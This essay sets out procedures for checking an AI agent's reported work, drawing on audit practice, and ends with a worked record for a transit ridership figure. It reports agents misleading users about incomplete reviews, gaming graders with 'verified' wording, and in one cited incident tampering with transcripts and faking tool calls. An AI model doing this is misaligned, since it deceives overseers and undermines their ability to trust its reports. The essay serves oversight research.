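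Sometimes a second checker has to see the first one's finding, for example to decide whether a suspected fault is real. *Veritas* gives its second agent only the finding and the source code, and tells it to try to refute the finding. Leaving out the first agent's argument makes the second less likely to be swayed by a persuasive explanation.

### A statement of what the agent did not check

An overseer can also require the agent to divide a claim into parts and mark each one as checked, not checked or impossible to check. This is meant to make the agent's report accurate and adds only a few sentences, but asking is not enough. Smyth and colleagues asked agents in their prompts to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and most reports of incomplete reviews still misled the user.

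The harness should therefore list whatever gaps it can. If the editor assigns 40 documents, the harness can list the ones the agent never opened. It should also record how much of each document the agent read, because in 17.8 percent of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. The agent still has to list the gaps that no log contains, such as not knowing whether the door sensors count accurately.

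### How people oversee agents in practice

These procedures require people to do more than look over an agent's report and its sources. Experiments suggest that looking them over is often not enough, partly because many people don't open the sources.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above four out of five. The study was small and used systems from 2025. Because participants were asked to judge accuracy, people probably open fewer sources in everyday use.

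References can raise trust even when nobody could use them to check anything. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans, found that reference links made people trust AI search results more, and that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one. But people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. A random citation may look out of place on the page, whereas readers usually have to click an invented link to find out it is broken.

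Showing people the agent's steps has similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to its actions. Twelve people used this display and an ordinary one to judge whether answers were correct. They took 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but their accuracy was similar, at 77 and 73 percent. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

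People also feel confident when their own checks have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

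In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the automatic checks, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they overlooked what it meant.

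In the second half of the experiment, after participants had seen their earlier results, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain some of the increase. They also fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. That last figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, regularly telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might help keep them alert.

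*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that people verified better when they could inspect, question and redirect an agent at each step. This takes them longer than reviewing a finished result, and someone has to be present while the agent works.

### Will agents learn to produce the paperwork?

Any requirement for evidence can teach an agent to produce what looks like evidence. Pan warns that a model will learn to write "verified X" if a grader rewards the words. More elaborate records have the same weakness if the agent writes them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

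The objection is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't write to them, and to base acceptance on results that the agent can't produce through paperwork alone. An agent can learn to write a convincing account of adding up monthly counts, but to reject a planted figure of 14 percent, it has to find out that the figure is wrong. It could learn to recognise planted claims, however, so the overseer has to keep writing new ones and keep them out of training data.

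Inspectors can also become less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits by the four largest firms with serious gaps in their evidence fell from 26 percent in the PCAOB's 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. It describes such quick improvement as doubtful and suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the inspections became lax after the government replaced most of the board and cut its budget. The falling rate is compatible with either explanation. An overseer of agents can tell the two apart by slipping some reports she knows to be false into the sample that her reviewers repeat and checking whether they still catch them.

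### Does checking cost more than it saves?

An agent saves little or no work if someone repeats everything it does. Careful checking is also slow. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

An overseer seldom needs to repeat everything the agent did. Checking a random sample takes about the same effort however much the agent produces, and programs can run many checks on every item. The program in *From Prose to Properties* was more accurate than the AI judges and nine to ten times faster. The PCAOB suggests examining every item when there are only a few large ones, when a serious risk leaves no other adequate test, or when software can do it effectively.

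For a single claim, an overseer can compare the cost of another check with the loss it would prevent. Suppose the agent has reported the ridership figure as verified, but the figure still has a 6 percent chance of being wrong. Repeating the calculation would catch 95 percent of such errors and take ten dollars' worth of the editor's time. The check would have a 5.7 percent chance of preventing a false statement, so it is worth doing if the mistake would cost her more than about 175 dollars.

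The objection is sometimes right. If the editor could answer a question herself in five minutes, giving it to an agent and checking the answer may take longer. When all the items are high-stakes and no program can test them, an agent may save little time.

### A verification record for the ridership claim

The following record applies these procedures to the invented ridership claim.

| Item | Entry | Written by |
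|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Bus ridership rose 12 percent in 2025", from the transit agency's press release | Editor |
| Test, fixed beforehand | Bus boardings only, calendar 2025 against calendar 2024. The claim passes if the increase is between 11.5 and 12.5 percent | Editor |
| System | Model name and version, harness version, run number | Harness |
| Source | Table of monthly boardings, found through the agency's statistics page and downloaded on 3 March 2026 at 10:14. Copy and hash sent to the editor at 10:15 | Harness |
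| Calculation | 2024: 40.0 million. 2025: 44.8 million. Increase: 4.8 / 40.0 = 12 percent. The agent ran no other calculations | Harness |
| What would have failed | A 2025 total below 44.6 million or above 45.0 million | Agent |
| Second source | Bus fare revenue rose 11 percent, from $61.0 million to $67.7 million, with no change in fares. This supports a rise of about this size, but not the exact figure | Second agent, without seeing the first report |
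| Contact with the agency | Email of 3 March asking which months and vehicles the figure covers. No reply by 5 March | Harness |
| Caveat | The agency marks the December 2025 count as provisional | Agent |
| Not checked | The accuracy of the door sensors installed in January 2025, and the reason for the increase | Agent |
| Conclusion | The agency's monthly counts show a 12 percent rise in bus boardings in 2025. The December count is provisional | Agent |
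| Responsibility | The editor repeated the calculation on 5 March and will check again when the agency finalises December | Editor, by name |

The editor can read this in about a minute. The conclusion gives the source of the figure and avoids the word "verified". The fare revenue gives her some reassurance about the sensors, because if double counting had produced most of the increase, revenue would probably not have risen by 11 percent. She could still be wrong if, for example, many passengers had switched from passes to more expensive single tickets.

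### Matching the demands to the stakes

The PCAOB requires auditors to obtain more evidence as the risk of a serious misstatement increases. Overseers of agents can do the same.

Suppose the ridership figure will appear in one line of a weekly newsletter, where a mistake would require the magazine to run a short correction. The agent can open the monthly table, calculate the increase once, link to the table and add a sentence on what it didn't check. The editor doesn't need to repeat the calculation that day. She can add the report to the pool she randomly samples each month, and plant a few false figures among the newsletter's other claims.

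Suppose the city council will use the same figure to decide whether to spend $30 million on new buses. The council should then require at least the full record. A person should repeat the calculation from the original table, and the agency's data office should confirm the totals in writing and explain how it tested the new sensors. The council should also see how well this version of the agent caught planted errors involving similar tables, and a named official should take responsibility for the conclusion. Since both the table and the press release depend on the sensors, the council could send people to count passengers on a random sample of buses and compare their counts with the sensors' for the same trips.
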